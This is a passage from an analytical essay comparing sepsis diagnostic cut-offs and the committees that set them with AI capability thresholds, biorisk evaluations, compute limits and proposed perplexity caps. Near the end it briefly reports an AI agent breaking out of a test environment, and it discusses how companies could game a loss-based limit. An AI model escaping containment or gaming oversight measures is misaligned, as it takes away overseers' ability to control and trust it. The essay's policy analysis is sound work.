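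LODS did at least as well as SOFA in both settings. Singer and colleagues explain that the task force preferred SOFA because it was simpler and more doctors knew it. In intensive care, qSOFA did much worse than SOFA, probably because sedatives, ventilators and vasopressors change the signs it measures.

Seymour and colleagues chose the cut-off of 2 or more points before the analysis and applied it to every score, although 2 is high on qSOFA, which has a maximum of 3, and low on SOFA, which has a maximum of 24. The most consequential number in Sepsis-3 was therefore an assumption, and none of these results justifies it. The AUROCs could not test it because they summarize a score's performance across all possible cut-offs.

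Makam and Nguyen (2016) raised this in the other letter, *Clinical Criteria to Identify Patients With Sepsis*. They argued that the study should have compared the scores as yes-or-no tests, because doctors would use them to sort patients into two groups. They also suspected that treatment had distorted the results. Seymour and Angus answered that ordinary measures of accuracy require a known set of true cases, which sepsis does not have. They had instead compared death rates above and below 2 points among patients with a similar background risk. In intensive care, patients with 2 or more SOFA points were 3 to 11 times as likely to die as those with fewer, compared with 1 to 2 times for SIRS.

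But the published figures also show that a cut-off of 2 does little to separate infected patients in intensive care who die from those who survive. It caught 98% of those who died, but also 90% of those who survived. Of all infected patients in intensive care, 91% had at least 2 SOFA points, and 18% of them died. The old SIRS rule picked out 84%, of whom 18% also died. SOFA's advantage was that a smaller share of the patients it left out died. Working back from the rounded percentages, about 4% of patients with fewer than 2 SOFA points died, compared with about 9% of those with fewer than two SIRS signs. In intensive care, then, the sepsis cut-off is useful mainly for ruling patients out.

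The official criterion also differs slightly from what the study set out to test. A patient now needs a rise of 2 points, and the task force asked for an analysis of the rise only afterwards. In intensive care, the rise had an AUROC of 0.70, a little below that of the full score. Nunnally and colleagues point out that 2 points can mean mild trouble in two organs or more serious trouble in one. Nobody knows whether these are equally dangerous in someone with an infection.

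### On an ordinary ward

The cut-off matters more outside intensive care. The second half of the records included 66,522 such patients with suspected infection, of whom 1,886 died and 64,636 survived. Two or more qSOFA points were recorded for 70% of those who died (about 1,320 people) and 22% of those who survived (about 14,220). A cut-off of two points would therefore have flagged about 15,500 patients, of whom 8.5% died.

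| Patients with | Share of deaths flagged | Share of survivors flagged | Patients flagged | Of those flagged, died |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 or more qSOFA points | 70% | 22% | About 15,500 | 8.5% |
| 2 or more SOFA points | 68% | 33% | About 22,600 | 5.7% |
| 2 or more SIRS signs | 64% | 35% | About 23,800 | 5.1% |

Compared with the SIRS criteria, qSOFA would have flagged about 8,300 fewer patients and still caught about 110 more of those who died. Moving a cut-off normally trades one kind of mistake for the other, but here a different measurement reduced both. The full SOFA score, which is the actual criterion for sepsis, improved on SIRS only slightly. (The 10% risk of death that Singer and colleagues give for 2 or more SOFA points covers patients in intensive care as well.)

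SOFA's weak performance on the wards may be partly due to missing tests. Outside intensive care, 62% of patients had no bilirubin result, which SOFA uses to score the liver, and 74% had no blood oxygen ratio, which it uses to score the lungs. Seymour and colleagues filled each gap with a normal value. Doctors do much the same at the bedside, and they tend to order tests for people who look ill. But a patient with undetected liver failure and no bilirubin result would have scored 0 for the liver. Doctors can check all of qSOFA's signs without laboratory tests.

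Like the AUROCs, these figures measure how well the scores predict death, not how well they detect sepsis. If doctors save a patient who has sepsis, flagging that patient counts as a false alarm. Seymour and colleagues also give the example of a patient with dementia, who will always have one qSOFA point for an altered mental state.

Nunnally and colleagues argue that a score that predicted death perfectly might be useless to doctors, who want to find the patients they can still save. They also show how errors build up when researchers use one stand-in for sepsis to check another. If a sign picks up 90% of patients with sepsis, and 90% of patients with sepsis stay longer in intensive care, then only 81% may have both, so even a good sign will look worse than it is.

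Seymour and colleagues also tested qSOFA on another 706,399 patient records from 165 hospitals, nearly all in the United States. Combined with the patients' background, it reached AUROCs between 0.71 and 0.78. These were lower than in Pennsylvania but well above chance, and in each set of records the combination did better than background alone. The analysis used past records of patients whom staff already suspected of having an infection, so it could not show what would happen when doctors began using the score.

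### Lactate above 2 or above 4

For septic shock, the task force worked in the opposite order. After reviewing how earlier studies had defined it, the members chose three signs by rounds of voting: low blood pressure, a continuing need for vasopressors, and raised lactate. They then looked for the combination of signs whose patients had the highest death rate. ACEP Now, a publication for emergency doctors, reported that the group examined six possible sets of criteria.

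The main data came from an international registry of 28,150 infected patients. Singer and colleagues report these death rates, adjusted for differences in the patients' underlying risk:

| Condition after fluid treatment | Died in hospital |
|---|---|
| Low blood pressure needing vasopressors, lactate above 4 | 49.7% |
| Low blood pressure needing vasopressors, lactate above 2 | 42.3% |
| Low blood pressure needing vasopressors, lactate 2 or less | 30.1% |
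| Lactate above 4 only | 29.9% |
| Lactate above 2 only | 25.7% |

The case for requiring both low blood pressure and a lactate above 2 is fairly strong. Patients with both died much more often than patients with either alone. The same pattern appeared in two sets of American hospital records, although the death rate for patients with both was 54% in one and 35% in the other.

The choice of 2 over 4 as the lactate cut-off is harder to justify from these figures. If the aim were only to find the patients most likely to die, 4 would be better and 6 probably better still, until the group became too small to be useful. A cut-off of 2 includes patients with a lactate of 3, who are in less danger than those above 4 but presumably still in considerable danger. Singer and colleagues give both death rates in their summary without saying why they chose the lower number. The choice can't be made from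 death rates alone, because someone has to judge how dangerous septic shock should be before it gets a separate name.

The registry also included only patients with at least two SIRS signs, so the task force tested part of its new definition on people selected by the criteria it was abandoning. This left out patients like the 80-year-old man with the kidney infection. The American hospital records had no such restriction, so the similar pattern there is more reassuring.

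Far fewer patients meet the 2016 criteria for septic shock than the older ones. Nunnally and colleagues describe a study of an English intensive care database in which 153,257 patients met the older criteria, and 26% of them died in intensive care. Only 39,262 met the 2016 criteria, and 47% of them died there. Nunnally and colleagues argue that excluding about three-quarters of the patients need not harm anyone, since doctors treat sepsis and septic shock in the same way. A strict cut-off is less risky when patients who fall short of it get the same care.

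### Counting computation

Lawmakers regulating AI have also picked exact numbers. The EU's AI Act uses a threshold of 10²⁵ training operations. California's SB 53 covers "frontier" models, defined as those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting any later fine-tuning. The law's strictest requirements apply to developers of these models that also have more than $500 million in annual revenue.

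A developer can estimate the number with a common rule of thumb, which multiplies the model's parameters (its adjustable numbers) by the tokens (fragments of words) in its training data, then by six. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens comes to 9 × 10²⁴, just under the European threshold. With 17 trillion tokens, it comes to 1.02 × 10²⁵, just over. The two models would probably be hard to tell apart in use, much like the patient with pneumonia before and after her creatinine reached 1.2.

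Lawmakers had good reasons to measure training computation. For years, models trained with more of it had been better at a wide range of tasks, and the improvement was fairly predictable. Developers can forecast the amount before training, but they can test capabilities only once they have a model. Unlike the results of capability tests, the amount of computation does not depend on how skilfully someone writes prompts. Computation on this scale costs millions of dollars, so the rule does not affect most small companies and university researchers.

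The amount of computation used in training has become a weaker sign of what a model can do, partly because training methods keep improving. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) uses a threefold increase in computation and a threefold gain in the efficiency of algorithms as an example of a year's progress. If efficiency tripled every year, an ability that first took 10²⁵ operations would take about 1.1 × 10²⁴ two years later, far below the threshold. Developers can also train a small model on the answers of a large one, which passes on some of the large model's skill using a fraction of the computation.

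Many models now also use computation after training to work through a hard problem at length before answering, and they do better when they can use more of it. Neither law's cut-off counts this computation or the tools a model can use, such as laboratory databases or software that lets it run its own programs.

A breathing rate of 22 meant much the same in 2016 as in the records from 2010 to 2012, because human bodies had not changed, but the significance of 10²⁵ computing operations changes every year. A cut-off that was well placed at first will therefore become less suitable unless someone updates it. The European law makes some allowance for this by letting a provider argue that its model is not a systemic risk despite exceeding the cut-off, and by letting the European Commission designate a model that falls below it. That makes the number more of a prompt for a closer look, like qSOFA,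 whereas California's definition depends on the number alone.

### Testing for dangerous biology

Testing what a model can do measures the danger more directly, but it is slower and the results are harder to interpret. For biological weapons, the quickest tests are sets of questions with known answers, such as why a laboratory procedure failed, which a computer can mark in minutes. One of the system cards that Anthropic publishes with its models lists several tests of this general sort, including virology problems with images, short computational biology tasks, and attempts to evade DNA suppliers' screening.

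Many of these tests have become too easy for current models. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found that most public multiple-choice tests on biorisk had saturated quickly, with models approaching full marks. In early 2023 models mostly scored below human experts, but they later clearly surpassed them. Once every new model gets nearly every question right, a test can no longer show which model is more dangerous.

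In expert red-teaming, specialists try to get a model to help with a dangerous project and judge how useful its advice would be. This tests abilities that a question set leaves out, such as spotting a bad plan or suggesting a better one. The result depends on who the experts are and how long they have.

The most direct safe test is an uplift trial, which measures how much better people do with a model than without it. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) describes one of Anthropic's. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring biological weapons. One group had only basic internet resources, and another also had a version of Claude with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. The institute listed no comparable trial at the six other companies it examined.

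A plan is still only a document, like the answer to a biology question, and models clearly help people answer those questions. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that access to AI raised novices' accuracy on computer-based biology tasks from about 5% to over 17%, often bringing them close to or above expert performance. On one set of long virology questions, though, novices with and without AI did about equally well.

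### A trial in a real laboratory

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether this kind of help carries over to physical work. They recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and gave a random half access to the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual filters on dangerous topics. The other half had the internet but no AI. For eight weeks, the participants worked alone in a Massachusetts laboratory on tasks that simulate making a virus from its genetic sequence. They used a harmless virus and chose the materials and methods themselves.

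The main measure was whether someone completed the three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Chance could easily produce a difference this small.

The AI models may still have helped. People with AI did better on four of the five tasks, most clearly in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded compared with 55.3% of those without it. They also tended to get further in tasks they did not finish. When Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks in one statistical model, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that AI made success less likely, to 2.62.

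The range is so wide because almost everyone failed to finish the core tasks. Hong and colleagues had planned the trial expecting 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish them. At the rates they saw, they would probably have missed even a real doubling. By a standard calculation, a trial would need about 350 people in each group to have a 90% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%. That is more than four times as many as they had, and each participant would have to spend eight weeks in a laboratory.

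The participants' experience suggests why good test scores carried over so poorly. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because sterile technique is easier to learn by watching someone. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences or recommended the wrong materials, and a beginner may not notice such errors. Four in ten participants who had AI never showed it a photograph of their work. People with more practice using the models might have got more help from them, so Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case.

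Anthropic's threshold for known weapons puts no number on "significantly help", so it is also unclear what result would have crossed it. Even if a large trial established that AI made success exactly 1.4 times as likely, people would still argue about whether 1.4 is significant. The sepsis task force at least had a number, 2, to apply to its scores, although it had assumed that number.

### The "zone of ambiguity"

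Anthropic (2026) acknowledged in February that its thresholds were much more ambiguous than it had expected. The company had hoped that it would be clear when a model crossed one, and that it could use this to persuade other developers and governments to act. Instead, some models clearly came near a threshold, but no one could say whether they had crossed it.

Biology was its example of this "zone of ambiguity". Anthropic's models now passed most of the tests that were quick and easy to run, so the company could no longer make a strong argument that the risk was low. But passing them was not strong evidence that the risk was high. The company had supported a long laboratory trial to get better evidence, but the results were also ambiguous. Such trials also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. Participants in the trial by Hong and colleagues, for instance,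 used models from the summer of 2025, and the results came out in February 2026.

The easy tests now have much the same problem as a SOFA score of 2 in intensive care. Because 91% of patients there reach that cut-off, doctors learn little about a patient who reaches it, and only a low score is informative. It would likewise be reassuring if a model failed basic biology questions, but the leading models no longer do. A harder test could distinguish between some of these models, as a higher cut-off would between patients in intensive care. But AI developers have no record of attacks to check the test against, so they cannot tell how hard it should be.

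Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that models could already guide motivated users in developing biological weapons. They want new tests built around the tasks that decide whether an attempt succeeds. The laboratory trial is some evidence against the stronger forms of their argument, at least for beginners using the models of 2025. It is much weaker evidence about people with some training, or about the models of late 2026.

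Anthropic responded to the uncertainty by putting the safeguards in place anyway, an approach much like the "buffer" in the Carnegie Endowment's paper. But the company also wanted the rest of the industry to take the same precautions, and it admits that its own doubts weakened its argument for them.

The novel-weapons threshold raises the same difficulty at a higher level, and whether the models meet it has depended on its wording. It used to cover AI that could "significantly help" the people of concern, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. A revision in May 2026 changed this to AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report concluded that its models might give significant help but did not meet the new wording.

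Because the easy tests are saturated, that conclusion rests largely on what a few specialists think. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of Anthropic's chemical and biological testing of one 2026 model, agreed that the model probably fell short of the novel-weapons threshold. But it found that the testing may have involved fewer than ten experts, with only three giving feedback on chemical weapons. It also questioned an automated test in which human participants had two to three hours and the model was limited to a million tokens, worth about $50. The reviewers estimated that the humans had between 2 and 10 times the model's resources, so the test may have understated what the model could do. Anthropic had not disclosed any outside check of its conclusion.

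## Choosing who decides and how they vote

A committee chose 2 as the lactate cut-off for septic shock. Ten years later, another committee considered a lactate cut-off for a more severe form of shock, couldn't agree on 2 or 4, and published no number. Whether a committee sets a number, and which number it sets, depends partly on who its members are and how many of them have to agree.

### Three panels

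| | 1991 conference | 2016 task force | 2026 panel on refractory septic shock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | Leading members of two North American medical societies | 19 specialists | 56 experts from 22 countries |
| Evidence | Published research and expert testimony | Published research and large hospital databases | A review of how earlier studies had used the term |
| Method | Consensus conference | Four meetings, emails and votes, with Delphi rounds for septic shock | Five Delphi rounds |
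| Result | Sepsis-1 | Sepsis-3, endorsed by 31 societies | 13 of 34 proposed statements accepted |

Nunnally and colleagues say the 1991 and 2001 definitions came from expert opinion. The 2016 task force relied much more on data, but its members still had to decide what to look for in the data. The American and European societies for intensive care each nominated a co-chair, Clifford Deutschman and Mervyn Singer, who picked the other members for their scientific expertise in sepsis. The group first met in January 2014 and held its fourth meeting a year later.

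For septic shock, the task force used a Delphi process. Members of a Delphi panel usually answer a questionnaire separately, see how the whole group answered, and then answer again. This makes it harder for one senior professor to dominate the discussion. After it finished, the task force sent its recommendations to other medical societies for comment and endorsement, but only its 19 members voted.

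The same two societies convened the 2026 panel to define refractory septic shock, which is septic shock that does not respond to the usual treatment. Researchers had been using the term with different cut-offs for blood pressure, lactate and drug doses. The European society's *Clinical criteria for the definition of refractory septic shock* (ESICM, 2026) reports that the panel's 56 members included nurses and pharmacists as well as intensive care doctors, and that they voted between May and September 2025. A statement needed at least 75% agreement to pass. *When Does Septic Shock Become Refractory?* (Amro and Rimawi, 2026) explains that the organisers also checked whether the answers were stable from one round to the next.

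### Thirteen votes out of 18

The members of the 2016 task force all agreed that the SIRS criteria were unhelpful for identifying sepsis. They also all agreed that "septic shock" should mean a more severe illness with a much higher risk of death than sepsis alone. They found it harder to agree on what to measure instead. Singer and colleagues report three votes on septic shock:

| Proposal | In favour | Share | Enough for a 75% bar? |
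|---|---|---|---|
| Low blood pressure means an average arterial pressure below 65 | 14 of 17 | 82% | Yes |
| Raised lactate reflects cells working badly | 11 of 17 | 65% | No, two votes short |
| Septic shock requires both low blood pressure and raised lactate | 13 of 18 | 72% | No, one vote short |

The last column applies the 2026 panel's rule to the 2016 votes. This is a little unfair to the 2016 members, who might have held another round if they had been voting under that rule. Still, with one fewer vote in favour, the present criteria for septic shock would have failed a common standard of agreement. Singer and colleagues themselves say that the decision "warrants revisiting".

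Members disagreed about lactate. Some thought a high level revealed "cryptic shock" in patients whose blood pressure was still normal, which would be a reason to count those patients too. Others worried that lactate rises for many reasons, and pointed out that a hospital without a lactate test could never diagnose septic shock if the definition required one. Requiring both low blood pressure and high lactate was a compromise that did not fully address either group's concerns.

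The members chose an average blood pressure of 65 mainly for convenience, because sepsis datasets recorded that measure most often. The 82% vote for it, though the clearest of the three, is therefore weaker evidence about the body than it may seem.

A doctor who looks up the criteria finds "lactate above 2" and "pressure of 65" side by side, with nothing to show that one had more support than the other. Singer and colleagues report vote counts in the body of the paper, but not who voted which way, how strongly anyone felt, or any vote on the choice between 2 and 4. Only two members disagreed outright about what lactate reflects, while four took neither side. Doctors can't see those four members' doubts in the number, and they apply it as if it were exact.

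Chance also affects the result more when a panel is small. Suppose that 60% of all sepsis specialists would support a proposal, and that organisers drew the panel from them at random. A panel of 18 would still reach the 75% bar about 9% of the time, and a panel of 56 less than 2% of the time. The 2026 panel's larger size is therefore an advantage, but neither panel was a random sample, and a larger panel chosen in a biased way will only give the biased answer more consistently.

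### Who was missing

Singer and colleagues list the specialties of the 2016 task force members as critical care, infectious disease, surgery and lung medicine. Emergency medicine is not on the list, although the task force intended qSOFA partly for emergency departments and ambulances. Emergency doctors had some say later, when the European Society of Emergency Medicine and the Japanese Association for Acute Medicine endorsed the result, though some other societies withheld their support. Nursing is not on the list either, although nurses usually count patients' breaths on ordinary wards. Two nursing organisations also endorsed the result.

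All 19 members worked in North America, Europe or Australia. Societies from India, China, Brazil, South Africa and Peru were among those that endorsed the definitions, but the lack of members from these countries may still have affected the criteria. The task force knew that many hospitals in poorer countries could not measure lactate, and suggested that their doctors make a "working diagnosis" from low blood pressure and other signs of poor circulation. One such sign is slow capillary refill, which a doctor checks by pressing on a fingertip and timing how long the colour takes to return. This test is free, but in 2016 the task force suggested it only as a fallback for hospitals that could not measure lactate.

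The 2026 panel, with members from five continents, put capillary refill into the definition itself, as an alternative to lactate. Amro and Rimawi note that doctors everywhere had become more interested in the test since 2016, so a panel like that year's might have made the same change even without the wider membership.

Nine of the 19 task force members in 2016 declared financial ties to companies, such as grants, speaking fees or places on advisory boards. One had consulted on sepsis for GlaxoSmithKline, Merck and Bristol-Myers Squibb. These companies have an interest in the definition because it helps determine which patients can enter a drug trial and which tests hospitals buy. There is no sign that these ties decided any vote, and the task force made two choices that a company selling tests would presumably not have wanted. It left out newer laboratory markers pending wider testing, and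 it declined to add lactate to qSOFA because measuring it would add cost and trouble without meaningfully improving accuracy.

Some members also had scientific positions to defend, which are harder to declare. Jean-Louis Vincent was lead author of the 1996 paper that introduced the SOFA score. Rinaldo Bellomo co-authored the Australian and New Zealand study that found patients whom the SIRS criteria missed. In 2013 Vincent and two other future members published an article calling for new definitions. It would be hard to find leading sepsis researchers without such histories, and the task force gave sensible reasons for preferring SOFA to the slightly more accurate LODS. But one reason was that doctors already knew SOFA, which was likely to persuade a panel of people who had used it for years.

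The sponsoring societies were not entirely separate from the task force either. They paid for part of the work and were two of the 31 societies that endorsed the result, and one task force member was president of the American society during the process. Singer and colleagues state that the societies chose the co-chairs but had no other role in the analysis or the writing.

Research on group judgement suggests that a panel's membership affects its decisions. Comparisons of medical panels have generally found that doctors who perform a procedure consider it suitable for more patients than other doctors do, even when both groups read the same evidence. Intensive care specialists see the infected patients who became very ill, while emergency doctors also see the much larger number who went home and might therefore worry more about false alarms.

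People also tend to stay near the first number they hear, which psychologists call anchoring. In a 1974 experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel rigged to stop at 10 or 65, then asked people what percentage of the United Nations' members were African countries. The median guess was 25 among those who had seen 10, and 45 among those who had seen 65. A Delphi panel faces a stronger version of this, because the numbers its members see come from respected colleagues. Some members who move towards the group's answer in a later round will have learned something, while others will just have deferred to the group.

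### A definition with one number left out

The 2026 definition of refractory septic shock has three criteria: lactate stays high or capillary refill stays slow, more fluid does not help, and the patient needs more than 0.5 micrograms of noradrenaline (a vasopressor) per kilogram of body weight per minute, or an equivalent dose of another drug. Doctors who suspect that another kind of shock is contributing should confirm the diagnosis with ultrasound, a requirement that 92.9% of the panel supported.

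The panel agreed that persistently high lactate belonged in the definition but split over whether the cut-off should be 2 or 4 millimoles per litre, so it gave no figure. A man might need 0.6 micrograms of noradrenaline, not respond to more fluid, and have normal capillary refill and a lactate that stays at 3. A hospital that reads "elevated" as above 2 would call his shock refractory, but one that reads it as above 4 would not.

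There is a good case for leaving the number out. If the organisers had forced a choice and 2 had won by a few votes, readers could not have told it from a figure with overwhelming support. Amro and Rimawi present the omission as a deliberate judgement that no single cut-off could capture the complexity of shock, and that a raised lactate should prompt doctors to interpret the result rather than automatically classify the patient.

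But the panel met because researchers were using different cut-offs, and the new definition still lets them. One trial may enrol patients with a lactate above 2 and another only those above 4, and both can correctly cite the new definition. The choice would affect their results, because patients above the higher cut-off were more likely to die in the registry that the 2016 task force used. Researchers may also return to the old cut-off of 2 by default, since the new definition applies to patients already in septic shock, which under Sepsis-3 requires a lactate above 2.

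For research, the panel could have asked researchers to report their results at both cut-offs, which would have preserved the disagreement and still allowed comparisons. Failing to choose a cut-off would be more serious in a rule that triggers treatment or payment, because such a rule needs a number. If the panel does not pick one, each hospital or insurer will have to, with less expertise and less publicity.

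The panel did agree on a cut-off for noradrenaline, 0.5 micrograms. A 2018 article, *Refractory septic shock*, had already described the condition as often requiring more than that. The panel may have anchored on this figure, but it may also have sensibly wanted to keep new studies comparable with old ones. The 2018 article also reported death rates of 80% to 90% among patients who needed more than 1 microgram and kept getting worse, so the panel could have chosen a higher cut-off. Amro and Rimawi warn that 0.5 reflects expert agreement, and that nobody has shown that anything in the body changes at that dose.

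The panel also failed to agree on how long shock must last, or how much treatment a patient must have had first, according to *The evolution of sepsis care*. The 2026 international treatment guidelines do not include the criteria, and ESICM says other researchers need to validate them before doctors adopt them. However, *Superior mesenteric artery Doppler parameters across sepsis severity spectrum*, a study of blood flow to the gut, has already used them, placing 23 of its 96 patients in the refractory group.

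### Companies as their own panels

Most AI capability thresholds have no outside panel. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each write their own, decide whether a model has reached them, and choose how to respond. They may consult outside experts, but they do not have to publish a vote or disclose any disagreement.

The 2016 sepsis task force wrote criteria mainly for other people to apply, and the risk was that its members would overlook the problems of an emergency department or a hospital with no laboratory. An AI company, by contrast, writes a threshold that could delay its own product. It knows its models better than anyone else does, but any ambiguity in the wording gives it some room to keep selling them. The people who would suffer in an attack or accident have no part in the decision.

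Experts on AI policy seem to dislike this arrangement. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) describes a joint project of the OECD and researchers at Oxford and the Centre for the Governance of AI. In autumn 2024 they invited 379 experts to rate 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). Of the 166 who took part, about 127 answered the questions on who should set thresholds.

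| Who should set thresholds? | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Panels including governments, companies, academics, civil society and affected people | 1.08 |
| Governments and AI companies together | −0.03 |
| Governments alone | −0.42 |
| AI companies for now, governments eventually | −1.03 |
| AI companies alone | −1.43 |

The statement in the last row did worse than any other in the survey. The highest-rated statement, at 1.56, was that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds. The second highest, at 1.54, was that conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set. Respondents were much less sure whether thresholds should be numerical. That statement averaged 0.62, and almost a third of respondents neither agreed nor disagreed with it.

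The survey is good evidence that few of these experts want companies to decide alone, but weaker evidence about what the thresholds should be. Respondents gave their views once, without the rounds of feedback that a Delphi panel has, and nobody had to settle on a figure. About two-thirds of those who gave a location were in the United States, the United Kingdom, France or Canada. Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that asking a long list of questions about thresholds may have given respondents the impression that thresholds are a good idea. They also ran a public consultation, but only 45 people took part.

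Their results also show how much a panel's membership can matter. People from the private sector averaged −0.17 on whether regulators should use training computation to pick out models for closer scrutiny, and everyone else averaged 0.79. A panel with one private-sector member in five would average about 0.60, or mild support, and an evenly split panel would average 0.31. The private-sector group was small, so the exact gap is uncertain, but choosing different members could clearly have changed the result.

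### Attempts at wider agreement

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to set thresholds beyond which they would consider a severe risk intolerable unless they could reduce it. They said they would define these thresholds with input from trusted outsiders, including their home governments where appropriate, and explain how they had decided. The promise led companies to publish frameworks, but it contained no common threshold and no procedure for agreeing on one, and each company could choose its own outsiders.

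The Frontier Model Forum has since brought its member companies somewhat closer together. Its briefs compare their thresholds and describe what they have in common. An association of developers is a reasonable place to agree on terms and testing methods, but it has an obvious weakness as a judge of how much danger the public should accept. The Forum seems to recognise this, since its 2025 brief on thresholds says that limits on risk involve difficult trade-offs between values and should be set after discussion among many kinds of stakeholders.

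A meeting at the 2025 AI Action Summit in Paris was a small example of such a discussion. The British government's AI Security Institute and the OECD invited people from Google DeepMind, Meta, the Frontier Model Forum, two outside groups, the EU's AI Office, and the nuclear and aviation industries. The OECD's summary records a warning against groupthink, because companies had converged on much the same short list of dangers and might neglect others. Participants also observed that a precise probability can hide a judgement about how much safety is enough, which is true of the lactate cut-off as well.

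The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, came from a more formal process. Independent experts drafted it for the European Commission and revised it after comments from companies, academics and campaigners. Companies can sign it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories must assess four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. However, each company defines its own tiers of risk and decides which are acceptable, subject to scrutiny by the AI Office. It is as if sepsis experts had agreed on which organs to examine but let each hospital choose its own cut-offs.

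### A shared limit on "model IQ"

In November 2026, OpenAI proposed something closer to a common cut-off. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that AI companies should compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. He published OpenAI's scores to start the process, although they would help competitors see where the company stood.

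A language model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text. Suppose the model gives the pieces that actually come next probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The "loss" is the average of the negative logarithms of these probabilities:

loss = −[ln(1/2) + ln(1/4) + ln(1/8)] / 3 ≈ 1.39

Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, which gives 4 here. On average, the model is as uncertain as someone choosing among four equally likely options. A better model that gave probabilities of 1/2, 1/2 and 1/4 would have a perplexity of about 2.5. The comparison is fair only if both models predict the same text, divided the same way.

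Eight days later OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, called for companies to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they want developers to show they have enough safeguards before passing each limit. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve. Altman and Brockman called perplexity the company's "closest approximation of model IQ" and said the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. They did not say where that limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

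Like the blood pressure figure of 65, perplexity is attractive partly because the records already exist. OpenAI's scores go back to GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT. Perplexity is also a less crude measure than the amount of computation, because it improves when a company finds a more efficient way to train. For this reason, a METR employee quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) considered it a much better guide than computation alone, but doubted that it was exactly the right measure.

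Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's own loss scores and offered to work on shared measures, but argued that loss misses much of what makes a model capable. Companies measure loss after the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The score therefore leaves out what the model learns in a later stage, reinforcement learning, when companies reward it for solving problems, writing working code and being helpful.

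OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss after the first stage of training, as Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, but they scored 127 and 149 on a measure of overall capability. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. Any limit on loss that allowed GPT-4o would also have allowed o3.

Kaplan also thinks the measure would be easy to game. A company that had reached the limit could stop improving the first stage and put more effort into reinforcement learning, which has safety problems of its own. It could also look for better training methods while it waited, then advance quickly once the limit moved. This objection is stronger than any the sepsis task force faced over lactate, because an AI company can redesign its training around a limit, while a patient's lactate level does not depend on where doctors set the cut-off.

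The objection is a stronger argument against relying on perplexity alone than against using it at all, and Pachocki's proposal allowed for other measurements. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* suggests three: how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how companies divide their computing power. Anthropic also plans to let outside evaluators work inside the company, with access similar to its own risk assessors'. That would help with verification, which the experts in the 2024 survey wanted most, though the company would still write its own thresholds.

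Another option is to limit the computing power that companies spend on making models more capable. In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) try to specify which work would count toward such a limit. They want a definition that still holds when companies relabel their projects to avoid it, and that reasonable experts would apply the same way. They would rather count some harmless work than miss work that speeds up AI, which in effect favors sensitivity over specificity. They state this preference openly, which the 2016 task force never quite did when it set its cut-offs.

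None of these proposals includes a panel to set the limit. OpenAI's leaders say that society must decide how far AI should exceed human intelligence, but they do not describe how it would decide. Someone would need to choose the panel's members, decide how many must agree, and publish any dissent. Those choices could affect the limit as much as the measure does.

### Agreement among competitors

Even a well-designed panel of AI companies might face legal trouble. US antitrust law restricts agreements among competitors, and a promise by rival companies to hold back their products can look like such an agreement, whatever the motive. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI development (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI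 and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026).

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety. Altman had said safety work did not need to wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts who answered the US Chamber of Commerce's question in *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Their caution is understandable, because an exemption for safety talks could also cover an agreement that mainly protected the largest companies from competition.

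Kaplan describes Pachocki's idea as one that companies could adopt individually, each committing itself to common limits. A company that acts alone is usually in a safer legal position than one that makes a pact, but it may lose customers to companies that don't hold back, which is why OpenAI wants shared rules. OpenAI temporarily stopped work on its strongest models in September after an AI agent broke out of a test environment, and Constantin quotes the company as saying that this came at "a real competitive cost".

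The sepsis societies had no comparable problem, because agreeing on a definition of septic shock did not stop anyone from selling a product. A closer equivalent to those societies for AI might be a panel convened by a government, as the European Commission did for its Code. Companies could supply data and argue for their preferred cut-offs, but only people with no product to delay would vote.

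## Attaching treatment, payment or safeguards to the threshold

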